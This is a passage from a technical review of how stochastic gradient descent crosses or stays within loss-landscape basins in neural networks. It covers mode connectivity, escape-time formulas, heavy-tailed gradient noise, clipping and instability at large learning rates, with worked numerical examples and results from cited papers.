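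They did find a barrier on the straight line between two separately trained solutions, but such a barrier may exist only because the path is straight. In the two-weight model with loss (uv − 1)², which they also use, the point halfway between the solutions u = 10, v = 0.1 and u = 0.1, v = 10 has both weights at 5.05 and a loss of about 600. Yet the curve uv = 1 joins the two solutions at zero loss. The highest loss on any one path between two minima is only an upper bound on the height of the lowest pass between them.

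### Counting barriers between steps

*A Walk with SGD* measured the full training loss along the route SGD took, at ten points between the weights before and after each step. It counted a barrier whenever the loss at one of those points was higher than at both ends. The table gives the counts for single passes through the data, each 450 steps long.

| Network and data | Pass 1 | Pass 10 | Pass 25 | Pass 100 |
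|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

The barriers that appeared late in training were small compared with the loss at that point. In most steps, the loss dipped in the middle instead, as if SGD were jumping from one wall of a valley to the other. In VGG-11 at a learning rate of 0.1, the loss at the ends of a step was on average 0.0625 above the dip in the first pass and 0.0025 above it in the hundredth.

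These counts are good evidence that single steps seldom jump over barriers, but they could miss a slow crossing, the kind Kramers' formula describes. At the pass of the two-valley loss, the curvature is −0.24 along the route and 1 across it, so a step centred on the pass is counted as a barrier only if it moves at least twice as far along the route as across it. In a network with many sharp directions, nearly all of a step's curvature comes from motion across the route, so a run could drift over a pass without adding to the count.

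The height of the dip also rose and fell from step to step. *A Walk with SGD* interprets this as evidence of barriers on the valley floor, and suggests that a large learning rate carries SGD over them by keeping it high above the floor. But a single bowl with many parameters would produce the same ups and downs without any barriers, because each step cuts through it along a different line.

Being high above the valley floor also doesn't necessarily help a run move along the valley. In the two-valley loss, the slope pulling a run back west stays the same however high the run swings to the north and south.

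### Nearly flat paths between separate solutions

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) searched for curved paths between separately trained image classifiers. They placed a chain of points on the straight line between two solutions and moved each point downhill at right angles to the chain. They added more points wherever the loss between neighbouring points was still too high. If the loss along a path stayed high, they looked for a detour through a third solution.

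They connected ten solutions for each architecture. The table gives the average training loss at the solutions and at the highest point on each path between them. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Network | Data | Loss at the solutions | Highest loss on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional network, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
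| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 |

An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so most of these paths are nearly flat by comparison. The true barriers may be even lower.

For SGD, however, a barrier's height matters relative to the temperature. The path for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 rises by 0.012. With the B = 128, η = 0.1 and curvature of 10 used in earlier examples, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives an exponent of 3 for that rise, so a run would cross it quickly. The formula of Mori and colleagues, in which the noise weakens as the loss falls, gives about 240. That figure is only an illustration, because their formula is for squared loss and these networks used cross-entropy. But a run whose noise has almost died away may be unable to cross a path that looks flat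 on a plot.

Draxler and colleagues attribute the flat paths to spare capacity. Their example is a tiny network that computes XOR (one input or the other, but not both) with two hidden units. Swapping the units' roles gives an equally good network, but every path between the two versions passes through networks that misclassify at least one input. If a third hidden unit can take over a role during the swap, the loss need not rise.

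A second hidden unit also removes the barrier between the two-weight model's solutions u = v = 1 and u = v = −1. Let the loss be (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − 1)², and set

u₁ = v₁ = cos φ, u₂ = v₂ = sin φ.

The loss is zero for every φ, and turning φ from 0 to π takes the first unit from 1 to −1. The second unit supplies the output while the first changes sign.

### Why SGD may not follow a flat path

Even a perfectly flat path can be hard to follow if the valley around it narrows. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the loss ½g(y)x², whose floor is the line x = 0. The floor is level, but the curvature g across it changes with y. Noise keeps x moving with variance T/g, and whenever x is away from zero, the slope pushes y towards smaller g. Averaged over x, y moves as if it were in the potential

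(T/2) log g(y).

Di Carlo and colleagues give T log g, which is too large by a factor of two. If the curvature in m directions grows by a factor of r along the way, the density of runs falls by a factor of r^(m/2). Doubling the curvature in 20 directions therefore reduces the density about 1,000-fold. This factor doesn't depend on temperature, because more noise strengthens the push back toward flatter regions as much as it strengthens the random motion along the valley floor. Raising the learning rate therefore speeds everything up without making such an entropy barrier less selective.

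They built paths between image classifiers with the method of Draxler and colleagues and found that curvature rose away from the ends, even where the loss was flat or lower than at the ends. They then started SGD partway along a path and moved it back onto the path after every 15 steps. The runs drifted to the nearest end, in some places even though the loss increased in that direction. They drifted faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates.

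This is direct evidence of the push, but only along one path at a time. Without the correction every 15 steps, SGD left the path. The ends of the path may also be unusually flat because noisy training selected them, in which case almost any route away from them would look sharper.

### When training settles on a basin

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss stays low on the straight line between them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) points out that this is a much stronger condition than connection by a curved path, and that separately trained networks usually fail it. Networks that share their early training often meet it.

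In 2020, Frankle and colleagues trained one network for k passes through the data, copied it, and finished training the copies with the data in different orders. If k was large enough, there was no loss barrier on the line between the finished copies, and k could still be small compared with the whole run. Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-20 and found that the barrier fell rapidly as k increased, but a bump in curvature on the line persisted to larger k.

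*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) changed one of two copies of a network slightly, then trained both on identical minibatches in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to produce a barrier between the finished networks, but the same change made later was not. Wider or shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but never completely stable near the start.

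Runs can diverge early without climbing a barrier, because two runs that start on opposite sides of one can both descend to different minima. The late agreement is more informative about escape, because if minibatch noise regularly carried runs over barriers late in training, copies with different data orders would often end up on opposite sides of one.

*Flat oceans* (2026) ran a similar test on fully connected and convolutional networks, copying the optimiser's state as well as the weights and training to 500 passes. Most pairs of copies stayed connected, while independent networks had much larger barriers. However, the threshold for counting a pair as connected was generous, since the loss on the line between them could rise above the loss at the ends by ten times the mean loss of the two ends. Networks connected at low loss could also compute noticeably different functions.

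### Tests on language models

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so the distance between two transformers' weights can overstate how different the models are. For example, reordering the attention heads doesn't change the function, and neither does rotating the internal coordinates if every layer compensates. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) removed such differences before measuring the loss along the line between independently trained Pythia models, a family of open language models. They matched the heads and hidden units, then trained the remaining transformations of both models to lower the loss on the line.

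| Pythia model | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 9.89 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |

So most of the original barrier came from different arrangements of similar functions. The remaining rise of 0.18 is not negligible, because it increases the model's perplexity, the exponential of its loss, by about 20%. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another open model, so size alone does not remove it.

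The result suggests that a run has little to gain from reaching the other model's original weights, because weights that compute the same function lie across a much lower barrier. Alignment does not provide a continuous path between the original weights, since a run can rotate its coordinates gradually at constant loss, but reordering heads is a discrete change.

Straight lines also overstate the barriers between small GPT-2 models. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) trained models of about 30 and 50 million parameters and found that a path with a single trained bend had a much lower barrier than the straight line.

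Different random seeds generally lead to similar results in pre-training. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. If the seeds led to basins of very different quality, the runs should have differed more.

Results are less uniform for fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues find that pre-trained networks are far more stable than randomly initialised ones, but that more pre-training made some language models less stable. They also cite a 2023 result by Juneja and colleagues that minibatch noise alone can lead fine-tuned language models to different basins.

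### Spurious minima that certainly exist

Some networks do have local minima that are not global. A simple case uses rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Let a network with one such unit compute

f(x) = v max(0, wx + b) + c.

Consider a network with a single ReLU unit, v·max(0, wx + b) + c. If wx + b is negative for every training example, the unit is off and the network outputs the constant c. Once c equals the average target, no small change to the weights lowers the squared loss. The gradients for w, b and v are zero on every example, so minibatch noise cannot switch the unit back on, and the escape time is infinite. A wide network avoids this trap because every unit in a layer would have to be off at once.

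*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* cites several proofs of spurious minima in nonlinear networks. Such minima can appear even in tree tensor networks when the conditions of the paper's guarantee, given in the previous section, do not hold. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* reports that zero-loss solutions form a single connected set in wide networks, but that this set can split in narrow ones, and different optimisers can then settle on opposite sides of a real barrier.

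*A Walk with SGD* reports that full-batch gradient descent with artificial noise of equal strength in every direction stalled at a high loss. Neither lowering the learning rate nor removing the noise helped, but switching to minibatch SGD did. A barrier or a very flat region may have caused the stall, but the researchers did not test which.

### Barriers in large models

In *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) studied a single unit whose weight vector has a fixed length and must satisfy random constraints. They used the usual limit for large models, in which the number of weights N grows while the number of constraints per weight stays fixed. They measured a barrier as the fraction of constraints violated on the shortest path between two solutions. If this fraction stays fixed as N grows, the number of violated constraints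 grows in proportion to N.

With few constraints per weight, the shortest path between two typical solutions crosses a barrier, but a small group of especially robust solutions connects to almost all the others without one. A detour through that group can therefore join any two typical solutions without crossing a barrier. SGD with cross-entropy found robust solutions, and there were no barriers between the solutions from independent runs once they satisfied every constraint. As the constraints per weight increased, barriers appeared even on the paths to the robust group. The calculation does not show that the lowest barrier over all possible paths grows with N, because it covers only shortest paths and detours made by joining them.

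A barrier of fixed height can also become harder to cross as a model grows. Near a minimum, equal noise in d curved directions adds about dT/2 to the loss. If the barrier is exactly as high as this total, the exponent in the escape time, which is the barrier height divided by T, is d/2. With 20 curved directions the exponent is 10, and a long run may cross. With 1,000 it is 500, and no run will cross unless the prefactor is extraordinarily favourable. The run's loss is already as high as the top of the barrier, but the excess is spread over all the directions instead of being concentrated along the one that leads out.

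### Slow training without a barrier

The paper on benign landscapes uses parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, to show how flat the saddles of a tree tensor network can be. The network can represent parity exactly, but at one saddle it has, in effect, learned half the task. Moving a small distance r from that saddle lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1).

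For n = 32 the power is 17, so at r = 0.1 the drop is of order 10⁻¹⁷. If the loss does fall as r¹⁷ along some direction, noiseless descent starting at a distance s takes a time proportional to s⁻¹⁵ to escape, compared with log(1/s) at an ordinary saddle. Kramers' exponential plays no part, because ΔL is zero. Noise moves the parameters around, but the slope is too small to guide them much toward a combination of changes that would lower the loss.

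Moving along a connected set of minima doesn't require climbing either. Where the loss is constant, noise spreads runs over a distance w in a time of about w²/(2T). With η = 0.01 and T = 0.005, moving one unit takes about 10,000 steps. The pass in the western valley of the first section is also one unit away, but a barrier of only 0.05 increases the time to 47 million steps. Halving T only doubles the time needed where the loss is constant. This drift stops if the noise vanishes where the network fits the training data perfectly.

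### Equilibrium inside one basin

Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, study networks with normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals so that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the distribution of such a network's outputs settles within a basin in roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Escape from a basin is much slower, so settling across all basins would take a time exponential in 1/√(ηλ).

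They prove that, when ηλ is small, a run almost certainly stays in its first basin for an exponentially long time while it spreads along that basin's minima. The apparent final state of training is thus a local equilibrium. The proof uses the diffusion model and assumes that the minima form smooth sets and that the noise can move the weights in every direction along them.

Di Carlo and colleagues trained their image classifier with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, so 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps. They lowered the learning rate after only about 11,700 steps, so their runs may not have reached even the local equilibrium.

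Li and colleagues tested the theory by training a network with 1,786 parameters on 1,280 handwritten digits, 15 times from each of two starting points. Each run lasted 800,000 steps, nearly 800 times 1/(ηλ). The spread among runs from the same starting point levelled off, but the distance between the two groups remained much larger than that spread. A second network, trained on small photographs, gave a similar result.

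This is consistent with two separate basins, but distance between weights does not prove a barrier. The groups might contain rearranged copies of the same function, or sit far apart on one connected set that takes longer to explore. Averaging the weights of runs from the same starting point lowered the loss at first but stopped helping after a few thousand steps, which suggests that the runs had spread along a curved set of minima.

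### Which picture fits which network

SGD probably stays in one basin when it trains a wide image classifier, since copies of the network made after the early phase of training remain in the same basin as they train further. Paths of low loss do connect the network's different solutions. Staying in one basin probably raises the training loss only slightly, because the solutions elsewhere are about equally good.

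Barriers are most likely to trap SGD at a high loss in small networks that have no more units than the task requires. Researchers have timed escapes in these same networks, so their experiments may overstate how much barriers matter in larger models.

The evidence for large language models is weaker because most of it comes from measuring loss along straight lines between trained models and from comparing seeds. It gives little reason to think that pre-training gets stuck in poor basins, especially if training stops while the loss is still falling. In fine-tuning, the basin a model ends up in may affect its behavior more than its loss. For tasks like parity, the flat saddle is a more plausible obstacle than a barrier.

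## Could heavier-tailed noise or larger steps make escape fast?

Under weak Gaussian noise, the time to escape a basin grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. Yet SGD trains networks well in a practical number of steps. According to *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, these two facts have led to the belief that SGD succeeds because its noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but far more common than under a Gaussian. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, similarly argue that the escape times predicted for light-tailed noise are too long to explain how SGD finds flat minima in a reasonable time.

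The argument has a gap at each step. Exponential growth describes how the wait changes with η, but the wait at a particular η can still be short, as it is in the double well at η = 0.1. The argument also assumes, usually implicitly, that SGD has to leave a basin to succeed, whereas the evidence in the previous section suggests that wide networks reach a low loss without leaving one. If some runs do escape quickly, the reason could be steps too large for the diffusion model rather than heavy tails.

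Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, raised two theoretical objections to modeling the noise as Gaussian. The first is that the Langevin diffusion can take time exponential in the number of parameters to reach its long-run distribution, so that distribution cannot explain which minima a real run finds. This is a good reason not to rely on that distribution, but it doesn't show that the noise isn't Gaussian. The second is that Gaussian escape times depend far more on a basin's height than on its width, which conflicts with the idea that SGD tends to find wide minima. That holds when the noise is equally strong everywhere, but Xie and colleagues derived a strong bias toward flat minima from Gaussian noise that follows the curvature. Şimşekli and colleagues also cite observations that SGD crosses no barriers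 except perhaps at the very start of training, which leaves little for a fast escape mechanism to explain.

### Escape by a single jump

Suppose that the probability of a gradient error larger than x falls as x^(−α). The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Below α = 2 the variance is infinite. To cross a pass at distance w in one step, SGD needs an error of about w/η, which has probability (η/w)^α. Leaving out constants, the mean wait is therefore

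(w/η)^α steps.

The wait does not depend on the height of the barrier, because a single step carries θ across without visiting the points between. With w = 1, η = 0.01 and α = 1.5, the wait is 1,000 steps. A Gaussian error would have to be 100 standard deviations to carry θ across in one step, so Gaussian noise can move θ across only through the combined effect of many small steps.

The table compares waits in the double well, where the pass is one unit from each minimum.

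| Learning rate η | Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | Power law, α = 3 | Power law, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,600 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 2 million | 8,000 | 89 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 125,000 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 million | 1,000 |

Noise with α = 3 has finite variance, so fast escape at small η does not require infinite variance. As η falls, escape under any power-law tail eventually becomes faster than the exponentially slow escape under Gaussian noise, although with a large α it may still take impractically long.

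Batch size also affects escape by jumps much less than escape under Gaussian noise. The average noise over B examples exceeds x mainly when the noise from one example exceeds Bx, which happens with probability of about B^(1−α) x^(−α). For α = 1.5, a batch ten times larger makes the wait only about three times longer, whereas under Gaussian noise it multiplies the exponent in the escape time by ten.

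*First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* gives the corresponding theorem for a continuous random motion with jumps, called a Lévy process. In one dimension, the mean time to move a distance a from the minimum is

(α/2)(a/ε)^α,

where ε is the noise amplitude. For SGD with errors of unit scale, ε = η^(1−1/α). Dividing the time by η gives (α/2)(a/η)^α steps, or 750 in the example, though the constant depends on how one defines unit scale.

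The paper's own contribution is a condition on the step size under which discrete SGD escapes the minimum at nearly the same time as the continuous process. Longer periods require smaller steps. For α = 1.5 and SGD's noise scaling, the condition fails at small η if the period is as long as the escape time. Later work avoids this problem by analysing the discrete steps directly.

### Jumps leave good minima too

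Under heavy-tailed noise, escape time depends on a basin's width, so a run leaves a deep, narrow basin sooner than a shallow, wide one. Over the long term, it spends most of its time in wide basins, whatever their loss. Under Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere, it instead spends exponentially more time in the lowest basin than in the others.

*Convergence, Sticking and Escape* shows that under heavy-tailed noise with α between 1 and 2, SGD in one dimension ends near the minimum of its starting basin if the number of steps is much larger than 1/η and much smaller than 1/η^α. At η = 0.01 and α = 1.5, those limits are 100 and 1,000 steps. At the same η, the upper limit for general finite-variance noise is 10,000 steps. After about 1/η^α steps, the heavy-tailed run starts to move among the minima.

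Large jumps can also make a run diverge. In the double well at η = 0.01, a jump beyond |x| ≈ 14 lands on a slope so steep that the next step overshoots and ends up even farther out. With α = 1.5, a jump that large occurs about once every 50,000 steps. Practitioners guard against this by clipping, which shortens any gradient or update that exceeds a set length.

### Clipping turns one jump into several

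If no update can be longer than b, then crossing a distance w takes at least J jumps, where J is w/b rounded up. The second jump has to come before the slope has pulled θ back, which takes about 1/η steps. A jump occurs in a window of that length with probability of about η^α/η = η^(α−1). Each extra jump therefore multiplies the wait by η^(−(α−1)), and the total is about

η^(−(1 + J(α−1))) steps.

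For η = 0.01 and α = 1.5, this gives 1,000 steps for one jump, 10,000 for two and 100,000 for three.

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (Wang, Oh and Rhee, 2021) proves this law for discrete SGD in one dimension and tests it in a simulation with α = 1.2. The simulation measured exit times from one basin without clipping, where escape took at least one jump, and at two clipping lengths, where it took at least two and three. The law predicts that exit time scales as 1/η to the power 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 in these three cases, and averages over 20 runs matched this closely. With Gaussian noise and η = 0.001, the runs never left the minimum where they started.

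Clipping hardly delays escape from a basin that one jump can cross, but it greatly delays escape from wider basins. The share of time spent in narrow basins therefore goes to zero as η goes to zero, provided that typical jumps connect all the basins. Wang and Rhee extended this result to many dimensions and to noise that varies with position. In their version, J is the smallest number of clipped jumps needed to leave the basin when θ can also slide downhill between jumps. Their theorem requires noise in every direction at every point, which minibatch sampling cannot produce when a network has more parameters than training examples.

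Wang, Oh and Rhee also tried the idea on image classifiers. The gradient noise at random initialisation was not heavy-tailed, so they had to add the heavy tails themselves. They multiplied samples of the minibatch error by a heavy-tailed random number and clipped the resulting updates. With a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 74.4% for ordinary SGD and 75.7% or 75.9% for two versions of the new method. Heavy-tailed noise without clipping gave 40.5%, and clipping alone made no difference. With data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule, the best version improved accuracy from 89.5% to 90.7%.

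The experiment shows that clipped heavy-tailed noise can improve test accuracy. It is not evidence that ordinary SGD has such noise. It also gives no reason to think that ordinary SGD was stuck at a high loss, since its runs already fitted every training image.

### How to measure a tail

Şimşekli and colleagues measured the gradient noise of fully connected and convolutional networks on three image datasets. They treated the coordinates of each gradient error as draws from a single distribution and estimated one tail index for all the coordinates. The noise seemed heavy-tailed in every network they tried, and larger batches changed the index very little. In most networks the index fell rapidly early in training, and accuracy jumped when the index reached its lowest value.

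Pooling coordinates in this way can create a heavy tail out of Gaussian noise. Suppose that 99% of a network's parameters have errors with standard deviation 1 and the other 1% have errors with standard deviation 100. In the pooled sample, about one error in 130 is larger than 30, a size that would practically never occur if every error had standard deviation 1. But each parameter's errors are still Gaussian, so they are almost never many times larger than that parameter's standard deviation. An escape by jumping requires an unusually large error in one direction at some point during training, so the relevant distribution is that of the error in a single direction across minibatches.

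Xie and colleagues repeated the measurement both ways and found the heavy tail only when they pooled over parameters. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) then ran formal statistical tests in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*. They fixed the weights of LeNet, a small image network with 62,006 parameters, and computed its gradient on CIFAR-10 for 5,000 minibatches of 100 images each.

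| Sample tested | Consistent with a power law | Consistent with a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, one minibatch | 81.8% of minibatches | 0.3% of minibatches |
| One parameter, all minibatches | no parameters | 66.8% of parameters |

These figures are for a randomly initialised network, and a trained one gave a similar pattern.

The tests do not show that minibatch noise is exactly Gaussian. A third of the parameters in LeNet fitted neither distribution. A sample of 5,000 minibatches is also too small to tell us much about errors that occur once in a million steps, and one such error would be enough for a run to escape a minimum that it would otherwise take billions of steps to leave. But noise with α = 1.5 in most directions would have been easy to detect, so the strong form of the heavy-tail hypothesis looks wrong for these image networks.

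### Transformers may be different

Language data give a better reason to expect heavy tails. Most words are rare, so the weights that represent a rare word receive almost no gradient from most minibatches and a large one from the few that contain it. This unevenness appears over time in a single direction, so it is not an artefact of pooling.

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, sampled gradient noise across minibatches for a small GPT-style model trained on web text. They estimated the tail index using the method of Şimşekli and colleagues and report heavy tails. They describe the noise in vision tasks as more concentrated.

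*Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) measured the index separately for different weight matrices of a language model with 287 million parameters. The index was near 2, the Gaussian value, for the attention matrices, and between 1.18 and 1.27 for the matrices that carry the output of each feed-forward layer back into the main stream of the network. An image network had values between 1.12 and 1.25. These estimates pool the coordinates within a matrix, so a wide range of noise scales among its entries could produce the low values.

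A power law can be hard to confirm from data even when it has been proved. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2020) studied SGD on a one-parameter regression with Gaussian data, one example per step and η = 0.5. Each step multiplies the parameter by 1 − X²/2, where X is the example's input. This random factor usually shrinks the parameter but occasionally enlarges it, and several enlargements in a row carry it far away. The resulting distribution has a power-law tail with an index of about 2.9, but a statistical test on a long simulation could not rule out a lognormal, which has a lighter tail.

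Here the distribution of the parameter's position has a heavy tail because the noise grows with distance from the minimum, so a test of gradients at fixed weights would miss it. But this mechanism does not make escape fast at small learning rates. In the regression example, the tail index grows roughly in proportion to 1/η, so large excursions again become exponentially rare.

### When each step overshoots the minimum

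A large learning rate can drive SGD away from a sharp minimum without any wait for a rare event. Near a minimum with curvature h, noiseless descent changes the displacement x to

(1 − ηh)x.

If h is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, so the distance grows exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the barrier height. With h = 25 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the displacement by −1.5, so it grows from 0.001 to 1 in about 17 steps.

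But a step size large enough to make a minimum unstable can still be too small for descent to leave the basin. In the double well, both minima become unstable at η = 1. Between η = 1 and about 1.6, noiseless descent that starts near a minimum keeps jumping around it but never crosses the pass. It moves between the valleys only when η is between about 1.6 and 2, and above 2 it diverges.

In 2018 Wu, Ma and E extended the stability condition to noisy steps. Take a minimum that fits every example perfectly, so that the minibatch noise vanishes there. The examples can still disagree about the curvature. If their curvatures have mean h and variance s², a step with batch size B multiplies the mean squared displacement by

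(1 − ηh)² + η²s²/B,

for batches much smaller than the data set. The minimum is stable in this sense only if the result is at most 1.

Suppose that one example in five has curvature 50, the rest have curvature 0, and η = 0.1. The mean curvature is 10, so full-batch descent reaches the minimum in one step. The variance is 400, so the factor is 4/B, and the minimum is stable at B = 8. At B = 1, on average, four steps in five leave x unchanged and one multiplies it by −4, so SGD moves away within a few dozen steps.

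The earlier formulas give an infinite escape time at a minimum with zero loss. But if the minimum is unstable, SGD almost never lands exactly on it, and any small displacement from it grows.

### Where an unstable run goes

An unstable run may end up in a flatter part of the same valley. For example, in the two-weight model with loss (uv − 1)², the curvature at the minimum u = 10, v = 0.1 is about 200. With η = 0.015, the stability limit 2/η is about 133, so this minimum is unstable. Starting from u = 10, v = 0.101, gradient descent without noise roughly doubles the error uv − 1 at each step, with alternating sign. After 12 steps the loss has risen from 0.0001 to about 850. The loss then drops sharply, and the run settles near u = 2.8, v = 0.36, where the curvature is about 16.

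Instability has quickly moved the run to a much flatter minimum, but the model computes the same function there, so the solution is no better.

Real networks seem to make similar adjustments continually. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically runs at the "edge of stability", where the largest curvature hovers around 2/η. If a run can reduce its sharpness by moving along the valley, instability won't necessarily carry it into another basin. A spike in the loss doesn't prove that the run crossed a barrier either, since the loss spiked in the two-weight example without a crossing.

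### Corrections before the limit

Large steps also speed up escape from minima that are still stable. In a quadratic valley with curvature h and Gaussian errors of variance σ², the variance V of the displacement stops changing when

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ².

The solution is V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)), whereas the diffusion model gives ησ²/(2h). The true variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). The diffusion model underestimates it by 5% at ηh = 0.1, by a factor of two at ηh = 1, and by a factor of ten at ηh = 1.8.

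Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2021), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive this result for many parameters and apply it to escape. Their main exponent is

(2BΔL/η) [s(1 − ηH_ae/2)/H_ae + (1 − s)/|H_be|],

which is the formula of Xie and colleagues with a correction to the part of the climb near the minimum. In the earlier worked example, where B = 128, η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.1 and the curvatures are 10 and −10, ηH_ae is 1. With s = ½, the exponent falls from 25.6 to 19.2. The mean wait drops from 8 × 10¹¹ steps to about 10⁹, a huge change that still leaves the run trapped for any ordinary budget.

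Liu and colleagues tested the correction by multiplying the whole loss by a constant r. The diffusion formula predicts that the escape rate divided by the curvature at the pass is the same for every r, but the measured ratio rose with r, as the corrected formula predicts. They had to rescale their curve by a fitted constant, so the test supports the trend but not the absolute rate. The corrected formula also fails near the stability limit. As ηH_ae approaches 2, the term for the minimum vanishes but the term for the pass remains, so the predicted wait stays finite even when the minimum is about to become unstable.

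### Momentum and adaptive steps

Momentum makes Gaussian escape faster but instability rarer. With momentum m = 0.9, the temperature is ten times higher at the same learning rate. In the double well at η = 0.01, this cuts the exponent from 50 to 5 and the wait to a few thousand steps, roughly the same as for plain SGD at η = 0.1. According to Liu and colleagues, a minimum is certain to become unstable only when its curvature exceeds 2(1 + m)/η, which is 3.8/η here, compared with 2/η without momentum. This threshold is 19 times higher than that of plain SGD at the same temperature.

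At a fixed temperature, inertia changes only the prefactor of the escape time. In Lee and colleagues' formula, raising the friction from 1 to 10 makes escape take about six times longer when the downward curvature at the pass is 1.

Instability creates a bias toward flat minima, which methods that adapt the step to the curvature can remove. The damped Newton method, for example, divides the step in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so the stability limit is the same at every minimum, however sharp.

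Sign-based optimisers block the jump route. In the simplest version, each parameter moves by exactly η against the sign of its gradient, so an enormous error moves it no farther than a small one. Let f be the probability density of the error at zero. On a slope g, the fraction of steps that go uphill is about ½ − fg. Balancing the uphill and downhill steps, as in the derivation of Kramers' formula, shows that the wait grows as

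exp(4fΔL/η).

This escape time is exponential in 1/η however heavy the tail is. In the double well at η = 0.01, the exponent is about 40 for Gaussian errors with σ = 1 and 29 for a standard heavy-tailed distribution with α = 1.5. The escape time in the heavy-tailed case therefore includes a factor of 3 × 10¹², whereas plain SGD would escape in about 1,000 steps under the same noise.

Yu and colleagues regard the limit on step size as an advantage. They prove that sign-based optimisers, including Lion and Muon, reach points with a small gradient even when the gradient noise has infinite variance. Their result concerns convergence rather than escape, but the optimisers used for large language models limit the effect of any single large gradient in a similar way. Heavy-tailed gradients in a transformer are therefore weak evidence that its weights make large jumps.

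### When each route beats Gaussian waiting

A single jump is the faster route only if the chance per step of an error larger than w/η exceeds the Gaussian escape rate per step. To matter in training, that chance must also be at least about 1/N, where N is the number of steps in the run. The error must still be this large after averaging and clipping. With B = 128, η = 0.01 and w = 1, one example would need a gradient of about 12,800 in the right direction to move θ out of the basin on its own. Jumps are therefore most plausible with very small batches, narrow basins, outlying examples and an optimiser that does not limit the size of its steps. If clipping makes several jumps necessary, the escape time still grows as a power of 1/η, as long as the clipping length stays fixed while η shrinks.

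Instability moves SGD away from a minimum faster whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The limit is lower if the curvature varies widely between examples and the batch is small. Instability is most effective early in training, when the learning rate is high. Cutting η tenfold raises the limit tenfold and can stabilize a minimum where SGD could not have settled before. SGD reaches another basin only if the growing oscillation carries it over the boundary before it finds a flatter place in the same valley.

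If the minimum is stable and there are no large jumps, escape time still grows exponentially with barrier height. Finite steps shorten it substantially once ηh is around 1, and momentum shortens it by raising the temperature, but with a high enough barrier, escape will still take longer than the training budget allows.
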